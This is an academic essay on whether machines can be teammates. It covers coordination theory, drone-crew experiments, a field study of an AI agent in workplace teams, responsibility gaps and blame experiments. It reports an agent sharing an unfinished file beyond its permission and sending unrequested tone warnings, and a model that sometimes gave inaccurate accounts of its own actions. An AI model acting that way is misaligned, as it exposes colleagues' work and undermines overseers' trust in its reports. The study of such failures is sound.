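Joint activity rests on the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to make the effort that coordination takes, even when it gets in the way of the parties' own short-term goals. If Alice leads Bob home in a convoy, she drives more slowly than she would alone and avoids complicated short cuts. The Compact also commits each party to correct misunderstandings and to tell the others before dropping out. It can hold between parties with different destinations, such as drivers on a motorway, who keep to the rules so that they all arrive safely. A driver who is rushing a passenger to hospital may put on her hazard lights to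 warn the others that she has stopped keeping to some of the rules.

The parties must also be able to predict each other, and to redirect each other when conditions change. Both abilities depend on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and count on each other to share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of two pianists, who have to be playing the same duet before they can match each other's tempo.

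People who share enough common ground can explain a situation to each other in a few words. Klein and colleagues describe a senior anaesthetist who came back into an operating theatre, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic." The resident answered, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic." The patient's heart was beating too fast. The resident meant that it had earlier been beating too slowly, which was worse in that operation, and that the treatment had raised the rate too far.

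People lose common ground as events unfold and each person sees different parts of them. One failure is so frequent that Klein and colleagues call it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One person assumes that another knows something. The other doesn't know it and doesn't realize he should, so he doesn't ask, and the first person takes his silence to mean that he does know.

In a flight simulation, a crew had to work out whether a wing tank was leaking or the fuel gauge was faulty. A leak would have unbalanced the plane, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no. The plane was handling badly, but he was keeping it level and thought the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

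Klein and colleagues think no procedure can prevent all such breakdowns, so people have to keep looking for and repairing them. Explaining what a request is for helps. Klein once asked an associate to send a colleague "the presentation" for a talk, and she sent the slides without the handouts for an exercise. She would probably have sent both if he had said the colleague was going to run the same session.

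Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, find the notion of common ground troublesome and want to describe joint activity without it. The cockpit example can be described their way, by saying that the captain asked about trouble when he needed to know about balance. But a designer who wanted to prevent the mistake would still have to find out what each crew member knew and what the others assumed he knew.

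### The ten challenges

Three of the ten challenges concern agreement. An agent has to enter into a Basic Compact, negotiate goals when the situation changes, and treat plans as provisional so that people can revise them. The route-planning websites of 2004 could do none of this. They offered the fastest route, the shortest route or one without highways, but not the least confusing one, which depends on the roads and landmarks a traveller already knows.

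Another three concern control. An agent has to be predictable, let people redirect it, and make its status and intentions obvious. In a simulator study that Klein and colleagues describe, pilots programmed their approach to a runway, including altitude limits at several points. When air traffic control moved them to a different runway, they entered the change, and the automation deleted the altitude limits. A human co-pilot would have known that the limits still applied. The only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or never understood what had happened, and another 12 noticed but could not recover before the plane broke the limits.

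An agent also has to help direct people's attention to what matters and limit the time and effort they spend on coordination. Suppose ice builds up on one wing. The autopilot corrects for the growing imbalance without alerting the crew. When it reaches its limit, the crew has to take over a plane that is already hard to fly. A human pilot would have mentioned that holding the course was getting harder. Designers usually add an alarm, but one with a fixed threshold tends to go off too late to help or so early that it becomes a nuisance.

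The last two challenges concern understanding people. An agent has to model what its partners intend and whether they are struggling, and interpret signals such as a pause or a faster pace. Few designers attempted this in 2004.

The challenges can conflict. An agent that keeps adapting to its user becomes harder to predict, and the user may then stop adapting to it because she no longer knows what to expect from it.

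Klein and colleagues offered the list both as a "blueprint" for designing and evaluating systems and as "cautionary tales" about technology that disrupts coordination. Shneiderman cites it only as evidence against machine teammates. Klein and colleagues did write that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of Basic Compact that people make with each other. But they could imagine agents one day being team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, who take language literally and have little sense of nuance.

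The five differed in emphasis. David Woods, together with Charles Billings, had argued that machines will always be worse than people at coordinating, which will always make mixed teams hard to design. Three of the others continued to work on the blueprint. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed coactive design, the method that the National Academies committee praises.

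The researcher William Clancey objected to the word "teamwork" and wanted to call agents "assistants", because he thought true collaboration requires someone with a personal project, not just a task. Klein and colleagues sympathised, but kept the word because it might help designers avoid unpleasant surprises. That is a reason to design with teamwork in mind, but it doesn't answer Clancey's conceptual objection.

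### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports on a project that tested how well a program could coordinate with people. The project used a simulated drone with a crew of three, which *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes in detail. A pilot flies the drone, a photographer operates the camera, and a navigator plans the mission. In each 40-minute mission, they try to photograph as many ground targets as possible, which requires them to pass each other information about the targets.

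*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew, including one with a program as the pilot. The program communicated in a restricted form of English. It didn't anticipate its partners' needs, so they had to ask for information, which delayed their work on the targets, according to the National Academies. The people then gradually adopted the program's way of working, and coordination broke down across the crew. Presumably they too had begun to wait for requests instead of volunteering information.

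So the people adapted to the machine, although it had not adapted to them. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* reports that crews with the program communicated more rigidly than all-human crews and, as a result, performed worse when they met unexpected barriers. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, also attributes the weaker coordination of mixed teams to agents that fail to anticipate.

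The program may not have been the only cause. In a companion experiment described in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) told some participants that their third crew member, who was really a person, was a synthetic agent. They told others that the third member was a person working remotely. In preliminary observations, participants tended to ignore the supposed agent and send it terse messages. If people did the same to the real program, they gave it less information, and even a better program might have had trouble anticipating their needs.

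The tendency to copy a partner's habits can also help. According to the National Academies, a synthetic teammate in the same research modelled good coordination and subtly coached the crew in it. People working with a machine that reliably passed on information early might learn to do the same.

### Predicting behaviour and understanding beliefs

To anticipate people, a machine may only need to predict what they will do, as a search dog does (a theory of behaviour), or it may need an idea of what they want and believe, including their false beliefs (a theory of mind).

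Suppose the photographer in a drone crew always asks for the altitude about a minute before each target. A program could learn this pattern and send the altitude in time without tracking what she believes. Now suppose the navigator changes the altitude limit for the next target while the photographer is busy. She carries on as usual, so her behaviour doesn't reveal the problem. To detect that she needs a message, the program has to track her belief that the old limit still applies. Assuming that she knows the new limit would be the kind of false assumption about another person's knowledge that leads to a Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown.

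The navigator's program could also follow a simple rule of announcing every change to everyone. That would catch the mistake without a theory of mind, but in a busy mission it would produce many messages that nobody needs. A theory of mind is therefore most useful where extra messages are a burden. Stowers and colleagues make a similar point about implicit coordination, in which people fit their actions together without discussing them. They want machines to build a model of what each teammate knows, wants and is likely to do next.

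The National Academies leave open how much a machine needs a theory of mind, and list the limits of AI systems with only a theory of behaviour as a research gap. They also note that a theory of mind is important for understanding deception, which might matter a great deal to a military team.

Even a good theory of behaviour may fit only the partners a machine learned from. OpenAI Five played worse with people than with copies of itself, and Stowers and colleagues cite later research which found that training alongside other machines had limited what it knew. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with far more information about how people talk and behave, but they may still know very little about the particular people they work with.

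### Five months with Team Agent

Qadri and colleagues studied Team Agent, such a model that joined existing teams. Over five months, in more than 20 teams, users and the agent produced over 41,000 conversational turns, and the agent gave more than 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. These users, 11 of them software engineers, had used the agent for between one week and five months.

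All the authors work for Google, and they include Team Agent's core developers. Other Google researchers, who joined after the agent was in use, ran the interviews and controlled the recruitment, analysis and framing. The developers saw only the final insights and anonymised quotations, and reviewed the finished paper. This arrangement probably limited their influence, and the paper does report many failures. But because the researchers deliberately chose users with both good and bad opinions of the agent, and weren't trying to measure how well it worked, the interviews show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

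Many of the failures came from a lack of common ground. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, and quoted old or speculative notes as if they were, in one user's words, "the law of the land". It mistook differences between successive versions of a document for errors. One morning a group of developers found a batch of comments about these supposed errors, and dealing with them took time from their work. Team Agent also responded to informal brainstorming by creating documents that nobody opened, and tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because he or she belonged to the group.

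Another user mentioned in the chat that a poster was going well and that the team would see it soon. Team Agent then posted a link to the unfinished poster. It had permission to open the file, but a colleague would have known that this didn't mean it had permission to share it.

The developers had tried to prevent one kind of leak by not letting Team Agent use its private conversations in group chats. A user pointed out that a good programme manager acts on what people tell her privately without repeating it, but the restriction meant Team Agent couldn't do that. Another admitted that human engineers also misjudge what they may share.

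Team Agent also misread tone. It took a sarcastic joke literally and sent the person who made it a private message objecting to the language. When colleagues had a lively debate, it interrupted to suggest that they meet to talk things over, and one of them then had to decline a meeting that neither had wanted.

It also did some things well. It persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to move to a side thread. It recovered a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead approved the document. One user said it had found a bug in a way no human would have tried.

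Users who disagreed about whether the machine was a teammate were often reacting to the same behaviour. Its emojis and small talk made one user trust it more, while another had never imagined that it would try to be a friend. Some users ranked it low, describing it as a "failing apprentice", a "talkative intern" or a new hire.

As in the drone crews, people changed their own habits to suit the machine. One team moved discussions about hiring to places where Team Agent couldn't read them. A user who had heard that the agent sent private messages about tone felt a need to be "super positive all the time". Another noticed that when the agent was the first to react to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with the problem and said nothing. The agent wasn't helping, so the person who had asked got no help.

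Several users thought that the agent should have to earn the right to act on its own initiative. They compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and harder ones after doing those well. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one user said. Some teams tried this by giving the agent low-stakes work in their own chats. Qadri and colleagues recommend that designers give agents their powers gradually.

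The recommendation is sensible but harder to apply to a machine than to a new employee. A person's success at one task usually helps predict how they will do at the next. But Team Agent could be excellent at debugging and hopeless at social norms, a combination that one user said doesn't usually happen in people. A team would therefore have to judge its performance on each kind of task separately before giving it more initiative there. Qadri and colleagues did not test whether giving initiative gradually works better.

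### How current agents do on the ten challenges

The table's verdicts on current language-model agents are based mostly on Team Agent. They are interpretations, since the users weren't asked about the ten challenges. Another design might do better or worse.

| Challenge | Verdict | Evidence | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Partly met | Answers and accepts correction, but gave a false impression that it was handling requests for help | Engineering for the behaviour; perhaps principle for the commitment |
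| Modelling others | Partly met | Noticed that a user's work had drifted from the plan, but mistook debate for conflict | Mostly engineering |
| Predictability | Failed | Swung between very good and very bad work | Engineering, and a trade-off with adaptability |
| Directability | Partly met | Takes instructions in plain language, but users couldn't tell whether they had lasted | Engineering |
| Revealing status and intentions | Partly met | Posts its work in the chat, but users called it a "black box" | Engineering |
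| Interpreting signals | Failed | Missed sarcasm and misused emojis | Probably engineering, but hard |
| Goal negotiation | Partly met | Can discuss goals, but had up to nine people giving it orders | Engineering and unclear authority |
| Collaborative planning | Partly met | People can revise its work, but couldn't easily undo a chain of edits | Engineering |
| Managing attention | Partly met | Calmed a busy channel, but tagged a vice-president in 16 bugs | Engineering |
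| Controlling costs | Failed | Left people to clear up needless comments and documents | Engineering |

Users compared the agent to interns and new hires, which is close to the novice that Klein and colleagues imagined in 2004. Like that novice, the agent was literal-minded and insensitive to nuance. It was not like a novice at debugging, where it could surprise experienced engineers.

Most of the failures look like engineering problems because a designer can say how to reduce them. For example, teams could label documents as drafts, and the agent could check before it shares a file. Directability is already much better in some specialised systems. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes an Air Force system in which one operator controls several unmanned vehicles and can change any part of a plan at any time. The software then reassigns the vehicles while keeping to her overall intent.

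Klein and colleagues also recommended enforcing limits from outside an agent, so that a faulty agent can't bypass them. Team Agent had some such limits, including file permissions and a list of people it could message. Instructions given in the chat were less secure. One user said the agent would agree when asked to respond less, but nobody could see where it had stored the change. The outside limits also depended on people. One user complained about the agent's private messages, which the developers had made optional, and didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them.

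Machines' trouble interpreting signals will probably be harder to fix. An emoji can mean "I'll do it" in one team and "I've seen this" in another, and members learn the difference over months. But new employees have to learn it too, so machines seem to lack experience rather than an ability they could never acquire.

The Basic Compact is the strongest candidate for a requirement that machines can't meet even in principle. Engineers can make an agent report trouble, correct misunderstandings and announce that it is giving up. Klein and colleagues also want it to understand and accept the team's goals. If accepting them means taking on an obligation, as in Gilbert's account of joint commitment, better reporting won't give the agent that obligation. A team could still coordinate well with an agent that behaved as the Compact requires without taking on the obligation.

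The conflict between adaptability and predictability is a different kind of limit because it affects people too. A colleague who changes her methods to suit everyone she works with can be hard to predict. Human teams handle this by working together long enough to learn how each member adjusts. Team Agent's users had little chance to do this, since some had known it for only a week and its developers were using the deployment to revise its design.

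## Who answers for the work

When a machine that works alongside people makes a serious mistake, somebody has to explain it and put it right. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered who that should be. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not accept claims after the journey, a rule given on another page of the site, and it refused to pay Moffatt the difference.

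Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, finding that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

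"Responsible" can mean at least four things in a case like this:

- Causing an outcome. The chatbot's answer led Moffatt to pay the full fare, in the way that a storm can cause a flood.
- Being responsible for a task, which means having the job of doing it. The chatbot's job was to answer customers, and presumably somebody at the airline had the job of keeping its answers correct.
- Being accountable, which means having to explain what happened and bear consequences such as criticism or dismissal.
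- Being legally liable, which means having to pay compensation or accept a penalty under the law.

Someone can be accountable without being liable. At an Australian hearing in October 2026, an OpenAI executive answered for an agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This is a form of accountability, whether or not a court ever finds the company liable.

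### The argument from accountability

The case against machine teammates runs as follows:

1. Teammates can hold one another to account for their parts of the work.
2. Nobody can hold a machine to account, because people can't meaningfully blame or punish it and it can't explain itself in the relevant sense.
3. So a machine is not a teammate.
4. Calling it one therefore misplaces responsibility, because it directs people to the machine for answers that only other people can give.

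The second premise's claim about explanation looks weaker than it used to. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Nyholm (2017) describes a responsible agent as one that can understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it. He pointed out that an automated car could not do this because it could not discuss the reasons for its driving. A language-model agent can have that kind of discussion. If someone asks Team Agent why it tagged a vice-president in 16 bugs, it can offer a reason, apologise and perhaps stop.

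The reason a machine gives may not be what produced its behaviour, and OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. People also make up reasons for what they did, so machines and people may differ here only in degree.

The claim about punishment is harder to answer. A company can retrain an agent or switch it off, but the agent has no salary or career to lose. Many employees are more careful because they could be fired, but it isn't clear that the prospect of being switched off has the same effect on an agent. Switching it off also doesn't give an injured customer the satisfaction of seeing a wrongdoer punished.

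### The responsibility gap

If the machine can't answer for its actions, the people who made it or used it are the obvious candidates. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes they can't fairly answer for it either. On his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour. With an ordinary machine they usually do. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have foreseen. If it then harms someone, nobody had enough control over it to be responsible for the harm.

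Nyholm summarises a similar argument by Robert Sparrow about autonomous weapons. Programmers can't fully predict what such a weapon will do, the commander's orders don't fully determine it, and the weapon can't suffer punishment. John Danaher added that people who have lost someone to a machine will want somebody punished but may find no suitable target. He called this a retribution gap.

Money can close part of the gap. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed that everyone who uses automated cars should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate victims without blaming any one driver for bad luck. But it deals only with liability, and a widow whose insurance claim succeeds may still want somebody to explain why the car did not brake.

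Nyholm thinks unpredictability is a poor excuse. If someone knowingly uses a dangerous device controlled by a randomising program, she is responsible for the harm it does because she knew she couldn't predict it. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) argues that deploying an armed robot is reckless if nobody can tell whether it will do its job properly, and that whoever deploys it is responsible. But if the designers have tested a system well, its users have taken proper care, and a small known risk still leads to harm, perhaps nobody is to blame. Köhler would call that an accident, as with any other instrument, rather than a responsibility gap.

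This deals with most everyday cases. Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its website and could have checked the answers it gave about fares. The answer is less satisfying when an agent does something nobody thought to test for. Whether that was an accident or negligence depends on how much testing proper care requires, and there is little established practice for judging this with new kinds of agent.

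### Finding the people behind the machine

Nyholm bases his own solution on the kind of agency that machines have. An automated car pursues goals and follows traffic rules, but somebody else chose the goals, and somebody can stop the car or change its software. He calls this supervised agency and thinks it is best understood as collaboration, in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does.

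Nyholm compares people and the machines they supervise to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches and gives orders if necessary. They are acting together, but the adult is the one to hold responsible. For the same reason, Nyholm thinks the people who supervise a machine can be responsible for what it does even when the machine does nearly everything.

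Nyholm applies this to two crashes in 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, the company accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and the man inside died, Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. Both companies promised to improve their technology, so Tesla came close to admitting that its car had helped cause the crash, even though it denied liability. Nyholm thinks each company's answer can be reasonable, depending on how the case is described. If the person in the car is actively supervising it, that person is responsible, but if engineers monitor the car and keep updating it, they are mainly responsible.

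But both descriptions can fit the same car, because the owner decides where to go and the manufacturer decides how the car gets there. Nyholm accepts that it is then very hard to say who is responsible for what. He suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works. Ownership and people's formal roles matter too.

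With Team Agent, these questions lead to several people. Qadri and colleagues report that an administrator on each team chose which folders the agent could read by default. Members could remove the agent from the chat, or tag any message or document to stop it reading that item. The developers, who understood the agent best, had told it to be friendly and sociable. Before it shared the unfinished poster, somebody had given it access to the file, the developers had let it post links without asking, and a colleague had mentioned the poster in the chat. All of these actions contributed to the agent sharing the poster, but none of these people had decided to share it.

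de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, presses this objection against Nyholm. She agrees that automated cars do not act independently of people. But several people may be involved without collaborating with one another, and then worries about a gap are still justified. Her objection seems right, although the gap is of a different kind from the one Matthias described. Plenty of people had some control, and the difficulty is in dividing the responsibility among them. An organisation can do a good deal about that in advance by naming one person to answer for the agent. It can do much less about a machine that nobody could control.

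### Partners or instruments

Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics, rejects Nyholm's word "collaboration". In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (Evans, Robbins and Bryson, 2023), she and two colleagues argue that we mostly don't, because collaboration assumes parties of similar status. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it reaches its goals, but people choose those goals. Respect for human dignity, and openness about what the machine is, may therefore require a sharp distinction between real peers and false ones.

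Openness matters because the people who choose a machine's goals may not be the people who work with it. An employee who thinks of a machine as a colleague may confide in it, even though it reports to her manager on the project's progress. If she thinks of it as her employer's equipment, she is more likely to ask who can read what she tells it and whom to complain to if it misrepresents her.

Whether the premise about status is true depends on what "status" means. If it means rank, the premise is false, since a surgeon can collaborate with a student in her first week. If it means being able to answer for what one does, the premise is more plausible, but Nyholm would still disagree. He counts it as collaboration when a child rakes leaves on a parent's instructions while the parent watches, even though the child may be too young to give reasons for what she does.

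Köhler reaches Bryson's conclusion for a different reason. He accepts that current machines have supervised agency, but says that acting together requires a shared intention. On Bratman's account, each party must at least intend that *they* do the thing. A passenger in an automated car need only intend to use the car to get home, and the car need only aim for the address. Neither has to intend that the two of them make the journey together. Köhler concludes that the car is an instrument, though also an agent, like a horse or a police dog.

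Köhler thinks the duties of people who use working animals carry over to AI. A trainer must prepare a dog properly for its job and warn buyers about the risks, and a police officer must keep the dog from biting bystanders. He expects stricter duties for AI because designers have far more control over a program than breeders have over a dog. This is only partly true of language models. A developer can change a model faster than a breeder can change a breed, but may find the model's behavior just as hard to predict as a dog's.

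Wood and the National Academies use working dogs to argue that a non-human can be a teammate, while Köhler uses them as examples of instruments. Yet Wood and Köhler expect much the same of the people in charge. Nyholm and Bryson's group also disagree about collaboration, but both leave responsibility with people. So calling a machine a teammate need not change who ought to answer for the work, although it might change whom people actually turn to.

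### Members who cannot fully answer

The inference from "cannot be accountable" to "not a teammate" is doubtful even for people. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work. If a human clerk had misinformed Moffatt, the airline would very probably have been liable for the mistake, and nobody would have concluded that the clerk wasn't part of the customer service team. Rivers therefore didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was more like a clerk or a brochure.

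Accountability can also be partial. When a 16-year-old apprentice in a restaurant undercooks the chicken, the head chef answers to the health inspector, while the apprentice answers only to the chef. Both belong to the kitchen team, even though the chef is accountable for the apprentice's work as well as her own.

A harder case is a woman with advanced dementia who still sings in a choir she joined 30 years ago. If she comes in at the wrong place, nobody asks her to explain, and reproaching her would be pointless and unkind. The other singers would still call her a member. So a group can include someone who isn't accountable at all. But she probably keeps her place because the others feel they owe it to her, and it is doubtful that anyone owes a program the same.

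The step fails for a teammate by function, as the argument from commitment did. It works better for a teammate by standing, because owing people something includes having to answer to them.

Defenders of machine teammates can also reply that authority and liability are separate from membership. The National Academies committee takes this view when it keeps people in charge and denies that calling people and machines a team makes their responsibilities equal. A hospital could list an agent as a member of the night team and name the nurse who answers for it. This is coherent, but the nurse would have to answer for the agent for as long as the hospital used it, whereas a chef who answers for an apprentice expects to do so for only a few years.

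Nyholm has also defended machines as colleagues. *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, which he wrote with Jilles Smids, proposes criteria for a good colleague and concludes that robots could meet many of them, at least in how they behave (The Ethics Blog, 2020). People care a great deal about what a friend or lover really feels, but they can be content with a colleague who is merely helpful and reliable.

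This approach only partly covers answering for mistakes. Admitting an error is behaviour, and a machine can do it, but bearing the consequences involves more than behaviour. When two engineers admit that they broke the payroll system, each knows that the other will also suffer for it.

Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, think Nyholm and Smids are too optimistic. They distinguish being colleagues, which two people can be without having met, from having a collegial relationship. Such a relationship can provide goods such as solidarity, recognition from someone who knows how hard the work is, and shared experience of a project's ups and downs. Bieber and Unruh argue that machines can provide at most some of these goods because they lack robust autonomy, an inner life and equal moral and political status. They think it is more important for policy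 to ask whether machines damage relationships between human colleagues.

Autonomous machines might change whom colleagues blame. If an agent and an employee work on the same file and something goes wrong, their colleagues may blame the employee because she is the one they can talk to.

### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand, and they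 did it badly. Elish argues that talk of pilot error drew attention away from how the automation had contributed to the crash.

Elish's idea is a useful check on Nyholm's view of the Tesla crash. A driver may officially be the supervisor, but people who watch a reliable machine for hours become inattentive. A manufacturer that knows this and still says the driver is always in control may be making her a moral crumple zone.

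Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, while Elish worries that the wrong person will get the blame. Four experiments offer evidence on how ordinary people assign responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,801 people online to read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. In some versions an employee worked with an AI system, and in others with a human colleague. An audit found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story did not indicate which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more for the employee. Some imagined that they were the employee.

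| Experiment | Participants | Employee judged | Mistake | Score with AI partner | Score with human partner | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | Falsified financial details | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
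| 3 | 296 | Themselves | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4, observer | 601 in both versions | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4, participant | | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (Nyilasy and colleagues also give the 64.6 as 65.6 elsewhere in the paper.)

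People assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system. They did so even when they were the human, which is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. In the first experiment, though, participants with an AI partner still took slightly less than half the responsibility. With a human partner, they had put more of it on the colleague, so having an AI partner mostly removed a bias in their own favour.

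Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see an AI system as less free to choose what it does. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. This is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, and some may have chosen ratings to fit that judgment. Participants also saw the AI system as having less of a mind than a colleague, but that did not explain how they divided the responsibility.

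The experiments have several limits. They all use imagined cases at a bank, and the researchers did not preregister them (publish their plans before collecting the data). The scale offered only the two partners, the employee and the AI system. In a real case, people might blame the bank that bought the system or the company that sold it, so the employee's share could be much smaller. Because every version described a team, the results can't show whether people would have judged the employee differently if the story had called the AI system a tool. Earlier research that Nyilasy and colleagues cite found that people readily blame an algorithm for errors, but mostly in settings that treated the person and the algorithm separately.

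The results also don't show that the employee was assigned more responsibility than she deserved. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as correct because participants had no evidence against either partner. That is reasonable if "responsible" means having caused the mistake. But some participants may have taken it to mean having to answer for the mistake, which an AI system can't do. On that reading, a score well above 50 for the employee would be sensible. A future experiment could separate the two meanings by asking who probably made the error, who should explain it and who should pay.

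Colleagues may hold someone who works with an agent more responsible than she thinks fair. In the fourth experiment, observers gave an employee with an AI partner a responsibility score of 64, while participants who imagined being that employee gave themselves 56. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance who may override an AI system and keep a record of what it recommended. With such a record, an employee could show that she had questioned a bad loan and that her manager had told her to approve it anyway.

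## Why people treat machines as team members

People often treat a machine as a colleague even when they know it can't owe them anything or be held responsible for its mistakes. Christopher Miller counted this habit as a reason to accept the idea of machines as teammates. The best-known research on the habit comes from Clifford Nass's group at Stanford, which summarized its claim in the 1990s as "computers are social actors". If a machine gives a few social cues, such as using language and taking turns, people apply the social rules they use with each other and then deny doing so.

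One such rule is politeness. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a stranger who asks how she did. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes a test of whether people are also polite to computers, with 22 participants who worked with computers every day. A text-only computer taught each participant 20 facts about Americans, gave a test and then praised its own performance. Half the participants rated its performance on the same computer, and the other half on another computer across the room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. When Reeves and Nass explained their prediction afterwards, all the participants were sure they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer.

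People also return favours to computers. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that users gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one.

### A shared name and a shared grade

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tried to get people to see a computer as a teammate. Social psychologists already knew two ways to make people feel like a team. One is shared identity, which something as small as a badge with a team name can create. The other is interdependence, which experimenters had created by making each person's reward depend on the group's performance.

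The participants were 56 undergraduates. Each of them ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight, a cosmetic mirror and two quarts of vodka, by how important they would be for surviving in a desert. The experimenter then gave each student two pieces of information, which Nass and colleagues varied separately:

- **Identity:** Some students learned that they were on the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer". The others were each a "blue individual" working with a "green computer".
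- **Interdependence:** Some learned that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. The others learned that their evaluation would depend on their own work alone.

Each student then discussed every item with the computer, typing on one screen and reading its comments, which were the same for everyone, on another. The program produced the computer's ranking by rearranging the student's own, for example by moving the second item to fifth place, and used no knowledge of deserts. This kept the amount of disagreement the same for everyone. Finally, the students ranked the items again and filled in questionnaires.

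The table gives an *F* value for each result. This value compares the difference between groups with the variation among people within each group. If a manipulation had no effect, a value above about 4 would occur less than one time in 20.

| Measure | *F* for shared identity | *F* for shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling part of a team with the computer | 0.88 | 12.46 |
| Seeing the computer as similar to oneself | 0.02 | 10.64 |
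| Seeing oneself as cooperative | 0.02 | 27.90 |
| Openness to the computer's influence | 0.02 | 14.34 |
| Rated quality of its information | 0.96 | 8.62 |
| Rated friendliness of its information | 0.62 | 4.92 |
| Moving one's final ranking towards the computer's | 0.23 | 10.80 |

The shared evaluation affected every measure, including what the students did with their rankings. The team name had no detectable effect, whether or not the students also expected a shared evaluation. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label may work only if it makes people feel interdependent. But with roughly 28 students on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the name, although Nass and colleagues don't think the sample was too small. Later experiments that vary the label alone are therefore a better test.

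Nass and colleagues also conclude that teaming with a computer has the same effects as teaming with a person. But none of their students had a human partner, so the conclusion relies on comparing their results with other researchers' experiments. The seven results are also not fully independent, because they used two of their three questions about cooperation to measure openness to influence as well.

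A student who expects to share a grade with a computer also has a practical reason to seek agreement with it, even if she thinks of it as a device. That reason could explain much of the cooperation and conformity, but it explains less well why she would find the same messages friendlier.

### Habit, pretence or belief in a mind

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) explain such behaviour as mindless. A familiar cue triggers a social rule, which people follow without considering whether it fits. Reeves and Nass trace this to evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people had no need to check. But the habit could equally be learned, since children spend years practising "please" and "thank you".

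Some of the evidence doesn't seem to depend on people crediting machines with minds. Nass and Moon report that people thought a specialist television set provided better content than a generalist one. People could make that judgment just by applying the rule that specialists are better, without asking whether it holds for televisions.

People may instead be pretending. Reeves and Nass tell a story about the entertainer Shari Lewis, who brought her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, to a US congressional hearing. After the puppet made a statement, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed. Reeves and Nass take this as an example of a puppet fooling an evolutionarily old brain, but the senator may simply have been playing along.

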